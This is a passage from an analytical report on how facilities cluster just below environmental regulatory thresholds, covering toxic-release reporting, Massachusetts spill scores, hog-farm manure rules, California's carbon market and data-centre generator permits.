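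The argument is weaker for the plants that EPA thought most likely to reclassify. EPA's main cost estimate covered plants that already emitted less than 75% of the threshold, or 7.5 tons of one pollutant. These plants were below 10 tons without the prospect of reclassification, so reclassification mostly rewards cuts they have already made, and in some cases lets them reverse part of those cuts. EPA also considered plants up to 25% above the threshold, such as the 12-ton plant, where the incentive could produce new reductions. The environmental groups had argued in 2019 that EPA had no reasonable evidence that plants would make such reductions.

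The expected savings suggest that many owners would give up major-source status even if they had to keep their controls running. EPA estimated that reclassification could save companies $90.6 million a year, in 2017 dollars, through lighter administrative requirements. That estimate does not depend on companies running their controls less, such as by burning less fuel in an incinerator or replacing filters less often. It is consistent with the permit review, in which nearly every plant gave up major status but kept its control methods.

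Under EPA's 2023 proposal, a plant could have left major status by keeping its existing controls, by using methods that the standard prescribed for reclassification, or by adopting others that the permitting agency had approved as preventing an increase in emissions. The owner of the 40-ton plant would have saved on paperwork but could not have turned the incinerator down to 75%. The 12-ton plant could still have become a minor source by cutting 2.1 tons.

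EPA left that safeguard out of the 2024 rule and said it was still considering other parts of the proposal. Under the restored 2020 text, whether the first plant stays near 2 tons depends largely on the conditions the state writes into the plant's new permit and any other rules that cover the same equipment.

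## Toxic chemical reports and spill scores in Massachusetts

A plant that crosses an air permit threshold may have to install new controls. Crossing a threshold of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the US public register of toxic chemical releases, requires only a yearly report, so an owner saves less by staying below it. But a plant that falls below the threshold no longer appears in the register, and readers may mistake its absence for a fall in pollution.

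Congress created the register in 1986, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people. In 2021, about 21,000 facilities filed 75,890 entries, according to *EPA Requires TRI Reporting of Small Concentrations of PFAS*, a note to clients from the law firm Kelley Drye.

A facility must report on a chemical if it belongs to a covered industry, such as manufacturing or mining, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles more than a threshold amount of the chemical in a year. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds for manufacturing or processing and 10,000 pounds for any other use. For some persistent toxic chemicals, including mercury and lead, it is 100 pounds or less.

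The running variable is therefore the amount of a chemical a facility handles, while the public sees the amount it releases. A plant that cleans metal parts with 9,900 pounds of solvent and lets 9,000 pounds evaporate does not have to report, but one that uses 12,000 pounds and captures all but 100 does. The threshold also depends on the type of use. A facility that uses 20,000 pounds of solvent to clean mixing tanks must report because the solvent counts as "otherwise used", but it would not have to report if the same amount became part of a paint, which counts as "processed".

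### Why facilities stopped reporting

The federal register does not publish how much of a chemical each facility uses, so readers can't tell whether a facility that stops reporting a chemical has stopped using it or just dropped below the threshold. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, used records from Massachusetts to estimate how much this matters. Under a 1989 state law, facilities there report use as well as releases. Once a facility exceeds a federal threshold for one chemical, it must report to the state every listed chemical that it handles in quantities above 10,000 pounds. If it stops reporting a chemical, the state invites it to explain why on the reporting form.

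According to an earlier version of the study, 1,092 facilities filed 23,200 reports on individual chemicals between 1990 and 1999. In 3,758 cases, a facility reported a chemical one year but not the next, and it gave a reason in 1,271 of those cases.

| Reason given | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still used the chemical, but less than the threshold | 844 | 66% |
| Other, most often that the state no longer listed the chemical | 153 | 12% |
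| Did not use the chemical that year | 96 | 8% |
| Switched to a different chemical | 87 | 7% |
| Stopped using the chemical without a substitute | 60 | 5% |
| Decline in business | 31 | 2% |

For the facilities that gave no reason, Bennear used a model to predict one from their industry, the year, their releases and how far above the threshold they had been. The model placed 72% of them in the first group.

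A facility can fall below a threshold without trying to. Facilities that had been close to 10,000 pounds were more likely to give the first reason, which could reflect either owners cutting purchases to avoid the form or ordinary changes in output. A 5% drop in orders would take a plant that uses 10,500 pounds below the threshold, but not one that uses 50,000. The form listed a decline in business as a separate answer, but a facility whose lower sales took it to 9,000 pounds could truthfully have chosen either. About one in nine of the facilities that dropped below the threshold later rose above it and reported again, which looks more like fluctuation than a plan.

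Whatever a facility's motive for dropping below the threshold, its subsequent releases are missing from the register. Bennear estimated the total missing under three assumptions about what facilities released after they dropped below the threshold.

| Assumed releases after dropping below | 1991 (million pounds) | 1999 (million pounds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 20.0 | −54% |
| About 5% less each year | 45.2 | 28.8 | −36% |
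| The last reported amount, for ever | 45.3 | 31.3 | −31% |

Readers of the register implicitly assume the first row. If the last row is right, missing reports account for 23 points of the 54-point decline, which is the basis for Bennear's published finding that non-reporting may explain up to 40% of it. Under the middle assumption, the share is about a third. It is at most 15% if we count only facilities that said they had dropped below the threshold.

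The last row must be too high for some facilities. A plant that uses less than 10,000 pounds of a chemical in a year can hardly release more than that, yet the method carries forward the last reported amount even if it was larger. Facilities that stopped reporting for any reason had released an average of more than 16,000 pounds the year before. But the 40% depends on starting in 1991. Between 1990 and 1999, reported releases fell by 37%, while the total under the last row's assumption fell by less than 1%, so nearly all of the reported decline could be due to missing reports.

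Bennear also sorted facilities into four groups of increasing releases, first using reported releases and then adding the highest estimate of missing ones. The published abstract says such rankings may be wrong up to 45% of the time. The error rate appears higher in the earlier version, where only 2,950 of 6,590 rankings (45%) stayed in the same group and the other 55% changed. Errors were most common in the group that looked cleanest, where two-thirds of facilities belonged in a worse group. That group held nearly half of all rankings instead of a quarter, presumably because so many facilities were tied at zero reported releases. Rankings of the worst polluters were more reliable, and about a quarter of them belonged in a better group.

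In 2001 EPA lowered the federal reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds, and the number of facilities reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444. Reported releases rose from 374 million to 443 million pounds, and about half of the increase came from facilities that had not reported lead the year before. Those facilities had been releasing lead that the register did not record, but the figures do not show that any of them had kept their use down to avoid reporting.

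### Do facilities aim for the line?

There appears to be no published McCrary density test at the TRI thresholds. Such a test needs data on how much of a chemical each facility used, both above and below the threshold. The TRI does not publish these amounts, and the Massachusetts records generally omit amounts below 10,000 pounds. The state records do cover both sides of the federal 25,000-pound threshold for processing, because many facilities must report chemicals to the state that they need not report to EPA. A cluster just under 25,000 pounds in those records would suggest that some facilities were avoiding the federal report, although a facility that already reports to the state has less to gain from doing so.

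EPA's site visits suggest that most facilities track their chemical quantities well enough to stay just below a threshold deliberately. Surveyors checked threshold calculations for reports covering 1987, 1988, 1994 and 1995. In every industry they examined, at least 85% of facilities worked from purchase and inventory records. A manager who counts drums of solvent as they arrive can tell when the facility is nearing the threshold and put off the year's last order until January.

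The surveyors found little sign of this. Facilities correctly determined whether they had to report more than 90% of chemicals. In the 1994 and 1995 reports, the surveyors found 18 missing forms and 36 that facilities had filed unnecessarily, often because they had misunderstood new guidance. Most of the missing forms were due to overlooked chemicals or arithmetic errors. One paint maker reported its xylene but overlooked another listed chemical, which made up 15% of the product according to the safety data sheet.

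Some facilities reported even when they knew they didn't have to. A paper mill calculated that it had used 9,700 pounds of chlorine, just under the 10,000-pound threshold, and filed a form anyway to be safe. A chemical company whose use of xylene had fallen below the threshold kept reporting it because it feared that stopping might prompt an inspection.

The visits are limited evidence against deliberate avoidance. The samples were small, and the surveyors relied largely on information from the facilities' own staff. The surveyors also checked whether facilities had applied the threshold correctly, so a plant that deliberately stopped at 9,900 pounds would have passed.

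### The 1% exemption for PFAS

Until 2024, facilities could use large amounts of PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) without reporting them or staying under any quantity limit. These synthetic compounds break down so slowly that even small releases can build up in the environment. Congress added 172 of them to the register from 2020, with a threshold of 100 pounds a year for each.

EPA's rules used to let facilities ignore a PFAS that made up less than 1% of a mixture they bought, or less than 0.1% if it was a carcinogen. EPA's *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023), which ended this exemption, gives the example of a facility that used 100,000 pounds of a product containing 0.5% of a listed PFAS. The facility used 500 pounds of the chemical, five times the reporting threshold, but did not have to count any of it. A facility that used 10 million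 pounds of a product with 0.9% PFAS could have left out 90,000 pounds. The exemption generally did not cover companies that made PFAS themselves.

Only 38 facilities reported PFAS for 2020 and 42 for 2021. Most were manufacturers or waste disposal sites, so EPA inferred that most users and processors may have relied on the exemption. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, compared the 38 facilities for 2020 with almost 30,000 potential dischargers. That comparison overstates the gap, because the potential dischargers may include sites that are outside the covered industries, have fewer than ten employees or have less than 100 pounds of any one PFAS.

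EWG also pointed out that a company could avoid reporting by formulating a mixture so that each PFAS stayed below 1%. This would be bunching on concentration, but the group gave no example of a company that had done it. EPA says many PFAS products were already below 1%, so nobody needed to dilute those. Some users may not have known they had anything to report, because suppliers could also leave ingredients below 1% out of what they told customers. A customer could buy 100,000 pounds of product containing 900 pounds of PFAS without being told.

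The 2023 rule removed the exemption for both users and suppliers, starting with reports for 2024. It also barred a short form that let facilities with up to 500 pounds of a PFAS in their waste and releases avoid stating the amount. EPA expected between 623 and 2,015 additional full reports a year, compared with 87 reports of all kinds for 2021. But reporting was already rising before the change, and EPA received 168 forms from 61 facilities for 2023, the last year of the exemption. To test the rule fairly, one would compare the 2024 reports with those for 2023 and allow for the upward trend. One would also check whether the new reports came from users, since in 2023 most reporters were still chemical makers or hazardous waste firms, according to *PFAS*, EPA's profile of the register's data.

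EPA has since proposed, in November 2025, a concentration exemption in a separate PFAS reporting rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act. That rule covers companies that made or imported PFAS between 2011 and 2022. Bergeson (2026), in *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule*, reports that the exemption would apply to PFAS concentrations of up to 0.1%. A company could leave out up to 100 pounds of PFAS in every 100,000 pounds of product.

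### Spill scores just below 350

The severity of a chemical spill is partly a matter of judgement, unlike a facility's purchases, which are recorded on invoices. In Massachusetts, whoever is responsible for a spill must hire a licensed contractor to assess it. From 1993 to 2014, the contractor filled in a score sheet covering the amount and toxicity of the chemicals, how people might come into contact with them, and the population, water supplies and wildlife nearby. A score of 350 or more normally put the site in Tier I. Sites below 350 went into Tier II, which meant cheaper permits, less government oversight and fewer public meetings.

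Contractors had reasons to please their clients. Some scored and cleaned up a site for a single fixed price, so they kept any money a lighter cleanup saved. Others advertised their success in getting sites into Tier II.

Marion and West (2024), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, examined the scores of 11,347 sites. The average was 250, and 13% of sites scored 350 or more. The density of scores just below 350 was more than three times the density just above it, a difference far too large to be chance. A curve fitted to the scores away from 350 predicted that 6.7% of all sites, or about 760, would score between 350 and 399. The shortfall in that range was 2.65% of all sites, or about 300, and a matching excess appeared between 325 and 349. Contractors had therefore marked down about 40% of the sites that belonged just above the threshold. Without these markdowns,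 Tier I would have had over 20% more sites.

The evidence of intent is much stronger here than in the TRI data, because one item on the score sheet let contractors add or subtract up to 50 points for unusual conditions at the site. Contractors used it to lower the scores of only 5.4% of all sites, but they lowered the scores of nearly a quarter of the sites that ended up between 330 and 349, and of none of the 90 that ended up between 350 and 359. If they had been making honest corrections, some sites would have dropped from, for example, 380 to 355. Removing these adjustments alone would eliminate almost two-thirds of the excess of sites below the line, though contractors without this option might have changed other items instead.

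This response to the threshold is a change in measurement, since a lower score does not make a spill smaller. It could still have been harmless if the score sheet was too strict and contractors were correcting for that. Marion and West argue against this because the state later replaced the score sheet with criteria that put many more sites in Tier I. That change suggests the state did not think the old system was too strict.

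Sites just above the line were also 31 percentage points more likely than sites just below it to reach the state's highest cleanup standard, "no significant risk". They were 20 points less likely to end with restrictions on land use, which allow some contamination to remain. Oversight probably explains part of this difference, but not necessarily all. Because contractors chose which sites' scores to lower, the sites just below the line included some with worse contamination or with owners who wanted a cheap cleanup.

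Among sites that should have scored just above the line, contractors moved a larger share below it in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The table shows these shares, with neighbourhoods divided at the median for each characteristic.

| Neighbourhood characteristic | Below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | 54% | 28% |
| Home value | 47% | 30% |
| White share of the population | 54% | 28% |
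| Share of adults with some college education | 55% | 24% |

One explanation is that a thorough cleanup adds less to the value of land in a poor neighbourhood, so the owner gains more from avoiding one. Another is that better-educated residents may watch cleanups more closely. When Marion and West considered race, education, income and home values together, only race and education still predicted which sites near the line fell below it. They caution against reading much into this, because the four characteristics tend to go together, and they could not test directly for racial bias among contractors.

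In 2014 the state replaced the score with a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether contamination could reach drinking water. The share of sites in Tier I rose from 11% in the year before the change to 25% afterwards. Some of that increase came from the new criteria, so it does not measure how much cheating the reform prevented. The differences in income, home values and education between Tier I and Tier II neighbourhoods shrank, possibly in part because more sites were moved into Tier I. The racial difference did not shrink, and Tier I sites were still more likely to be in whiter neighbourhoods.

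## Hog farms and carbon emitters before and after a threshold took effect

Marion and West had spill scores only from years when the 350-point threshold applied, so they had to estimate the distribution without it. For American hog farms and California's carbon emitters, researchers have records from before and after a threshold took effect. Comparing the two periods helps rule out rounding as the cause of a cluster, but the comparison can still be misleading if something else changed at the same time. A standard barn size was spreading among hog farms, and California changed who had to report.

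### Manure rules above 2,500 hogs

Hog farmers usually spread manure on fields as fertiliser. A large farm may have more than nearby crops can absorb, and rain washes the excess into streams. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), 5,000 hogs produce about 1.2 million gallons of manure in the six months it takes to raise them for market.

Since the 1970s, rules under the federal Clean Water Act have put farms with 2,500 or more hogs of at least 55 pounds in their strictest class. At first this had little effect, because a farm that would discharge manure only in a major storm did not need a permit, and farmers could judge for themselves whether they were exempt. In 2003 EPA required every farm in the class to apply for a permit and to have a plan limiting the manure spread on each field to what the soil and crops could use. After lawsuits from industry and environmental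 groups, EPA stopped requiring every farm in the class to apply in 2008 but tightened the rules on the plans.

The 2003 rule created a notch at 2,500 hogs, because the plan had to cover the whole herd's manure. A farmer who went from 2,499 hogs to 2,500 might have to rent more land or pay to truck manure away. The threshold had not changed, so any new cluster of farms just below it was more likely to be a response to the higher cost of crossing it.

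Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, looked for such a cluster in the US Census of Agriculture, which counts farms every five years. They studied farms that only fatten hogs for market, because nearly all the animals on those farms weigh enough to count towards the threshold. In 2002 the distribution of farm sizes was smooth around 2,500 hogs, but by 2007 it had a sharp break there, according to their short 2012 summary, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*.

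In 2007, an estimated 7.7% of the farms that would otherwise have had between 2,500 and 5,000 hogs were staying just below the threshold. Among new entrants, the estimate was 10.5%. Chicago Policy Review reports rates of around 20% in Ohio and Missouri and less than 3% in Nebraska and Wisconsin, and the 2012 summary gives a maximum of 23%.

These herd sizes come from the census rather than permit applications, so farmers had less reason to understate them. That makes it more likely that the farms really did keep fewer hogs.

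### Two barns of 1,200

The cluster was at 2,400 to 2,499 hogs, which is also the size of a farm with two standard 1,200-hog barns. These barns became more common between 1997 and 2007, so the number of farms with 2,400 hogs would have grown even without the rule. Sneeringer and Key explain how they dealt with this in a preliminary version of the study, *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (2010).

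They fitted the usual smooth curve to bins of 100 hogs, leaving out multiples of 500 and 1,200. They then compared the excess at two barns with that at one and three, where the threshold gave farms no reason to stop expanding. The table gives each excess as a share of all farms in the sample.

| Hogs on the farm | Standard barns | Excess in 2002 | Excess in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 to 1,299 | 1 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
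| 2,400 to 2,499 | 2 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 3,600 to 3,699 | 3 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The excess at 2,400 in 2002 was therefore no larger than the barns would explain. Five years later it had more than doubled, while the excess at the other two sizes had hardly changed. Subtracting the average excess at those two sizes (1.1%) from the 2.6% at 2,400 leaves 1.5% of all farms, or about 153, that were avoiding the rule.

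In the draft, these 153 farms were 4.6% of all farms, of any size, that would otherwise have been above the threshold. Without the adjustment for barns, the figure was 7.6%. The published figure is almost the same, at 7.7%, but it excludes farms with more than 5,000 hogs. In earlier years, about two-thirds of the large farms in the draft had fewer than 5,000. If that was still true in 2007, excluding the larger farms would raise the draft's adjusted figure to about 7%. The two versions therefore roughly agree, although the published one covers fewer states.

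The adjustment could also be too large. The 2,500-hog threshold predates the popularity of these barns, and builders may have settled on a capacity of 1,200 partly because two such barns stay below it. If so, some of the excess that Sneeringer and Key attribute to barns would be a response to the threshold.

### Which states, and how much growth

After adjusting for barns, the draft finds significant clusters in Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, North Carolina and Ohio in 2007 but none in those states in 2002. The clusters can't be attributed to the federal rule alone, because states enforce it and several were rewriting their own livestock rules at about the same time. North Carolina had also restricted new and expanding hog farms since 1997.

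Sneeringer and Key took these clusters as a sign that the rule was costly in those states, and tested whether farms there grew more slowly. They left out Ohio because it already had a cluster in 1997. In the other four states, the average farm that stayed in business grew by 73% between 1997 and 2002 but by only 37% between 2002 and 2007. In seven states without a cluster, growth slowed from 47% to 33%. The slowdown was 22 percentage points larger in the states with clusters, and they estimated the difference at 23 to 28 points using regressions.

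This is much weaker evidence than the cluster. The largest slowdown, of more than 50 percentage points, was among farms with fewer than 750 hogs, most of which had little reason to worry about a 2,500-hog threshold. The overall difference was tiny and not statistically significant when measured in hogs instead of percentages. The four states had also been growing unusually fast before 2002, and may have slowed for reasons unrelated to manure regulation.

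### Water downstream in Iowa

Farms that stay below the size threshold matter more if they cancel out the benefits of regulating larger farms. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, tested whether this happens in Iowa, which raises about a third of US hogs. They matched state hog farm records to downstream pollution monitors, using data from 2000 to 2012.

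Ammonia concentrations downstream of large farms fell by 6 to 8 percentage points after the 2003 rule. The fall was greatest in months of heavy rain, which is consistent with farms spilling less manure and losing less of it from fields. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen levels showed little or no improvement. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. Because the number of mid-sized farms grew relative to large ones, the rule had little discernible effect on water quality overall.

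Chen attributes that growth to avoidance, saying in Ohio State University's news release *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025) that the rule encouraged many small and mid-sized operations to enter the industry and stay below the cutoff. This explanation is plausible. Suppose an investor builds two barns on one site instead of three, and somebody else raises the remaining 1,200 hogs on another exempt farm. The region has just as many hogs, but none of those 3,600 are on a farm that needs a manure plan.

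It is harder to say how much of the growth in mid-sized farms happened this way, because Iowa's hog farms had been getting larger for decades as larger farms have lower costs. Farms with fewer than 500 head held about 80% of the state's hogs in 1982 and just under 30% in 2012, according to Agricultural Policy Review's *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations*. As small farms expand or give way to bigger ones, the number of mid-sized farms can rise even if no one is avoiding a threshold.

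The 153 farms that Sneeringer and Key identified nationwide also seem too few to offset the gains from regulating Iowa's large farms. However, their method counts only farms with 2,400 to 2,499 hogs, so it would miss an owner who stopped at 2,000 to leave a margin. Chen and colleagues may be observing a broader response that a test near the threshold cannot detect, or they may be attributing to the rule some growth that would have happened anyway.

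In a petition, the Iowa Environmental Council counts 2,500 livestock facilities in Iowa that are slightly below the large-farm threshold "to avoid regulation". That number includes every facility near the threshold, not only the excess mass. In the 2007 census data, 3.3% of hog farms were in the bin just below 2,500 hogs. A smooth distribution would put about 0.7% of farms there, and barn sizes account for another 1.1%, so the rule explains fewer than half of the farms in that bin.

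The effect on overall water quality may still be a modest improvement, even though researchers can't distinguish it from zero. But Sneeringer and Key point out that when EPA estimated the costs and benefits of the 2003 rule, it did not account for farms changing size in response. If many farms did, EPA overstated the benefits.

### California's 25,000-tonne line

California's carbon market opened in 2013. It requires facilities that emit 25,000 tonnes or more of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, to hold permits for their emissions. A facility that reaches the threshold needs permits for all its emissions, not just those above 25,000 tonnes. The average auction price rose from $10 to $22 a tonne over the years Oumarou studied. Buying permits for 25,000 tonnes would cost $250,000 a year at the lower price and $550,000 at the higher one, though any free permits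 would reduce this.

Oumarou compares emissions in 2011 and 2013. In 2013, a cluster of firms appears just below 25,000 tonnes, and the number of firms drops steeply at that threshold. Neither pattern appears in 2011. The cluster disappears without the firms that joined the data after 2011, so Oumarou attributes it to new entrants. On average, about 40% of firms were exempt. That share reached 50% in 2020, when exempt firms produced 1.5% of emissions.

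Statistical tests give weaker evidence of a cluster than the graph does. Oumarou ran a newer version of McCrary's density test for each year from 2013 to 2021. A test statistic with an absolute value above about 1.64 is significant at the 10% level, and one above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| Year | All firms | Firms present in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| 2014 | 0.58 | −0.05 |
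| 2015 | 1.71 | 0.86 |
| 2016 | 1.08 | −0.07 |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 1.89 |
| 2018 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 2019 | −0.70 | 0.87 |
| 2020 | 1.93 | −0.18 |
| 2021 | 2.03 | 2.64 |

For all firms combined, the break is significant in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021, but only in 2017 and 2021 at the stricter 5% level. There is no sign of a break in 2013, the year shown in the graph. The strongest result in the table is for existing firms in 2021, which does not fit the conclusion that new entrants account for the cluster.

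The direction of the break is also unclear. Bunching makes McCrary's statistic negative, but Oumarou does not state whether the newer test subtracts in the same order. If it does, the positive values mean more firms were just above 25,000 tonnes than just below, the opposite of what avoidance would produce.

### Old factories that looked new

A more basic problem is that California changed its reporting rules between the two years that Oumarou compares. Most factories had to report their 2011 emissions only if they reached 25,000 tonnes. Under the California Air Resources Board's *Amendments to the Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, the reporting threshold for emissions from burning fuel was 10,000 tonnes from 2012. Oumarou treats the state's register as though every establishment had to report throughout.

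Before the change, only power plants reported emissions between 10,000 and 25,000 tonnes, according to the board staff's *Initial Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* (2010). A food factory that had emitted 18,000 tonnes a year since the 1980s would therefore have first appeared in the 2012 data. In Oumarou's analysis, it would count as a new entrant below the carbon market's threshold, even if the factory had not changed.

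The new reporting requirement for smaller facilities would produce the main patterns that Oumarou reports. The share of firms below the line jumped by more than 10 percentage points between 2011 and 2012, when those facilities had to start reporting. Restricting the sample to firms present in 2011 removes them, so the extra firms below the line would disappear whether or not anyone was avoiding the carbon price.

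New small reporters could account for a change of about this size. If the register held 450 facilities in 2011 and 135 of them (30%) were below 25,000 tonnes, adding 75 small facilities would raise the number of small ones to 210 out of 525, or 40%. An extra 75 is plausible because the board's staff expected the number of reporters to rise from about 600 to about 750, though some of the additional reporters were fuel suppliers. The same reform let power plants below 10,000 tonnes stop reporting, which would have lowered the share of small emitters.

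Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Oumarou finds that entrants emit about 43% less than established firms in the same city and industry (a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale). Firms that leave the data emit about 87% less than other firms. Oumarou describes entrants as closer to the threshold, but the regression measures the size of a firm's emissions relative to 25,000 tonnes, not its distance from that figure. Small factories joining the register and very small power plants dropping out would contribute to these differences.

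The reporting change explains why more facilities appear between 10,000 and 25,000 tonnes, but it doesn't explain a sharp break at 25,000 in later years, when facilities on both sides were reporting. If the breaks in 2017 and 2021 reflect more facilities just below the line than just above it, they are still evidence that some firms were staying under it, though the carbon price may not have been the only reason. Under the staff's proposal, facilities below 25,000 tonnes could use standard emission factors and did not need an outside verifier. An owner could therefore reduce paperwork by staying below, and nobody independent would check a declared figure of 24,900 tonnes.

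A better comparison would start with 2012 instead of 2011. The 10,000-tonne reporting rule already applied to that year's emissions, but the carbon market had not yet opened, so a cluster that first appeared in 2013 or later could not be due to the change in reporting. Some firms may have adjusted in advance, so this comparison could understate the market's effect. Researchers could also use air permits or business records to check when each supposed entrant opened. Until someone does this, the Californian data are poor evidence that new firms choose to be small.

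Oumarou also uses a model to estimate the economic gains from abolishing the exemption while holding total emissions constant. The abstract reports a 0.2% rise in productivity, but the paper's table and text report 0.02%, along with a 0.05% rise in output. The smaller productivity figure seems more likely to be right, since the table and text agree.

The model understates the share of firms below the threshold, which is the feature of the market that matters most here. In the model, 3.7% of firms are below the threshold and 6.5% are exactly at it, while in the data about 40% are below. The largest fifth of emitters produce 44% of emissions in the model, compared with 92% in the data.

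### Why newcomers might respond more

New firms can stay below a threshold more easily than existing firms that have already invested in going over it. Suppose that each year a hog barn earns $30,000 after feed and labour, the loan for building it costs $25,000, and crossing the 2,500-hog threshold adds $12,000 in regulatory costs. If a third barn would put a newcomer over the threshold, the newcomer builds only two, because the third would earn $5,000 after the loan payment but add $12,000 in regulatory costs. A farmer who already has three barns must repay the loan either way, and keeps the third open because closing it would save $12,000 but give up $30,000.

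A farmer with two barns who is considering a third is in the same position as the newcomer, because only the first two barns are sunk costs. Existing firms should therefore respond mostly by not expanding, which is harder to see in a single year's data than shrinking.

The hog figures are consistent with this reasoning, though the difference is not enormous. About half of the farms in the 2010 draft's 2007 data were new since the previous census. If that was also true near the threshold, avoidance rates of 10.5% among new farms and 7.7% overall imply a rate of about 5% among continuing farms. New farms would then have been about twice as likely as continuing farms to stay below the threshold.

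Some of these entrants may not have been new either. Sneeringer and Key matched farms by census identification number and kept only those that specialised in fattening hogs, so a farm that gave up breeding to specialise, or received a new number, could look like an entrant. In the seven states without a cluster, 78% of farms apparently left the sample between 1997 and 2002, a rate high enough to suggest that many had changed category instead of closing. But in every census the sample included farms with as few as 100 hogs, so this problem would not create a sudden surplus of entrants just below 2,500, whereas a lower reporting threshold could in California.

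Sunk investment is also a weaker explanation for carbon emitters. Oumarou argues that existing firms rarely replace the equipment that determines their emissions because it is expensive. That may be why a plant emitting 40,000 tonnes stays above the threshold. But a plant emitting 25,500 tonnes could get below it by burning 2% less fuel, without replacing any equipment, and might save several hundred thousand dollars a year if it had to buy its permits. If the carbon price mattered to firms near the threshold, some existing firms should have moved below it too.

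## Data centres that seek synthetic minor permits

Most AI data centres are new, so their builders can plan for a Clean Air Act threshold before they buy equipment. At most sites, diesel backup generators are the main source of pollution. A large data centre has dozens of them, which can be enough to make it a major source under EPA's default assumption that each one runs 500 hours a year.

Pennsylvania DEP (2025), the state's environmental regulator, says data centres are "generally permitted as synthetic minor sources". Operators accept limits that cover the whole site. Some states put the term in the permit's title, as in the Alabama Department of Environmental Management's *Synthetic Minor Operating Permit* (2025) for the Dotier data centre in Montgomery.

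### Limits of 24, 50 and 100 tons

One Georgia site has 37 diesel tanks designed to sit beneath generators, all with 2025 installation dates. According to Georgia EPD, the state's air regulator, the applicant asked for a limit of 24 tons of nitrogen oxides in any 12 months, which makes the site a synthetic minor source under Title V. The limit suggests that the threshold is 25 tons. It also keeps the site's benzene emissions below a separate state threshold for toxic pollutants.

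If each of the 37 generators emitted 30 pounds an hour, like the twenty in the earlier example, together they would emit about 278 tons in 500 hours. Under the 24-ton limit, each could run for about 43 hours a year.

The Washington State Department of Ecology calculated that one data centre's new generators could emit 367 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without pollution controls, assuming 500 hours of operation. This exceeds even the 250-ton threshold for new construction in areas that meet air quality standards. The generators would reach 100 tons in about 136 hours and 250 tons in about 340. They need a state permit whatever limit their owner accepts, because Washington reviews minor sources starting at 2 tons a year.

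Microsoft's application for a Wisconsin data centre listed 39 main generators of 3,000 kilowatts each. The company calculated that the site could emit more than 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. To stay below 100 tons, it proposed enforceable limits and selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to break down nitrogen oxides. Microsoft counted the site together with another of its data centres, so the two would share one limit. The owner of the Houston tank terminal had instead sought a separate limit for each stage.

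Federal rules generally count adjacent facilities in the same industry as one source if one company controls them. This matters on a large campus because the buildings would then share one limit. Virginia DEQ (2025), which regulates the largest cluster of data centres in the United States, issued a memo on how to decide whether a group of data centres is one source or several.

ALL4, an environmental consultancy, reports that owners of data centres around Phoenix agreed to stay under 50 tons of nitrogen oxides while the threshold was still 100, because they expected a change in the area's ozone classification to lower the threshold to 50. A researcher looking for a cluster just below 100 tons would miss these sites, even though their owners were responding to the threshold they expected.

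In April 2026 Virginia passed a law to curb pollution from new and expanding data centres, and developers hurried to get ahead of it, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data centers raced to beat Virginia’s new clean air law*. Separately, Virginia DEQ now expects data centres that apply for permits from 1 July 2026, including minor permits, to fit their diesel generators with controls equivalent to Tier 4, the strictest federal class for such engines. The cleaner generators could still end up polluting more, because state law lets them run outside emergencies.

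These applications are good evidence that companies that train AI models will restrict their use of equipment to stay below a regulatory threshold. But the restrictions have little effect on their operations. A generator that runs for 20 hours of testing a year can stay within a 43-hour limit unless there is a long power cut, and the limit does not reduce the number of chips in the building. Training compute, by contrast, is the main input to an AI model, so a developer that limited it would be restricting the product itself. The generator permits therefore provide no direct evidence about how developers would size training runs.

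### More hours for generators

Federal engine standards let emergency generators run without limit in an emergency and for up to 100 hours a year otherwise, as Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025) explains. EPA (2025) clarified on 1 May that certain engines could supply power for up to 50 hours a year in non-emergency conditions. The guidance is not binding, but it makes it easier for data centres to join schemes that pay customers to use less grid power when demand is high.

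In the spring and summer of 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders during very hot weather. Some directed grid operators to have data centres run their backup generators as a last resort before declaring the most serious level of grid emergency. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page updated in October 2026, classifies this as emergency operation, so these hours do not count towards the 50-hour limit.

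A data centre could comply with these engine standards and still exceed its synthetic minor limit, unless the permit or an emergency order excused it. At the assumed rate of 30 pounds an hour, 50 hours of non-emergency running would produce about 28 tons at the Georgia site, more than its annual limit of 24 tons. Some permits also rule out such use directly. Georgia EPD has drafted terms that allow generators to run only for testing and maintenance, during power cuts or when a site's own systems fail. From May to September, testing must take place between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m.

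EPA's page does not change how applicants calculate potential to emit. The agency has put more effort into reducing the delay that comes with major status. In September 2025 it answered a request to start some work on a chip factory in Arizona before the factory had its major source permit, and its May 2026 proposal would redefine when construction begins. If companies can build more while they wait for a major source permit, they will have less reason to stay minor.

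State rules can make staying below the major-source threshold more attractive. Texas, for example, offers data centres a simplified permit if they are minor sources, according to *Why air permitting matters during the data center boom*.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

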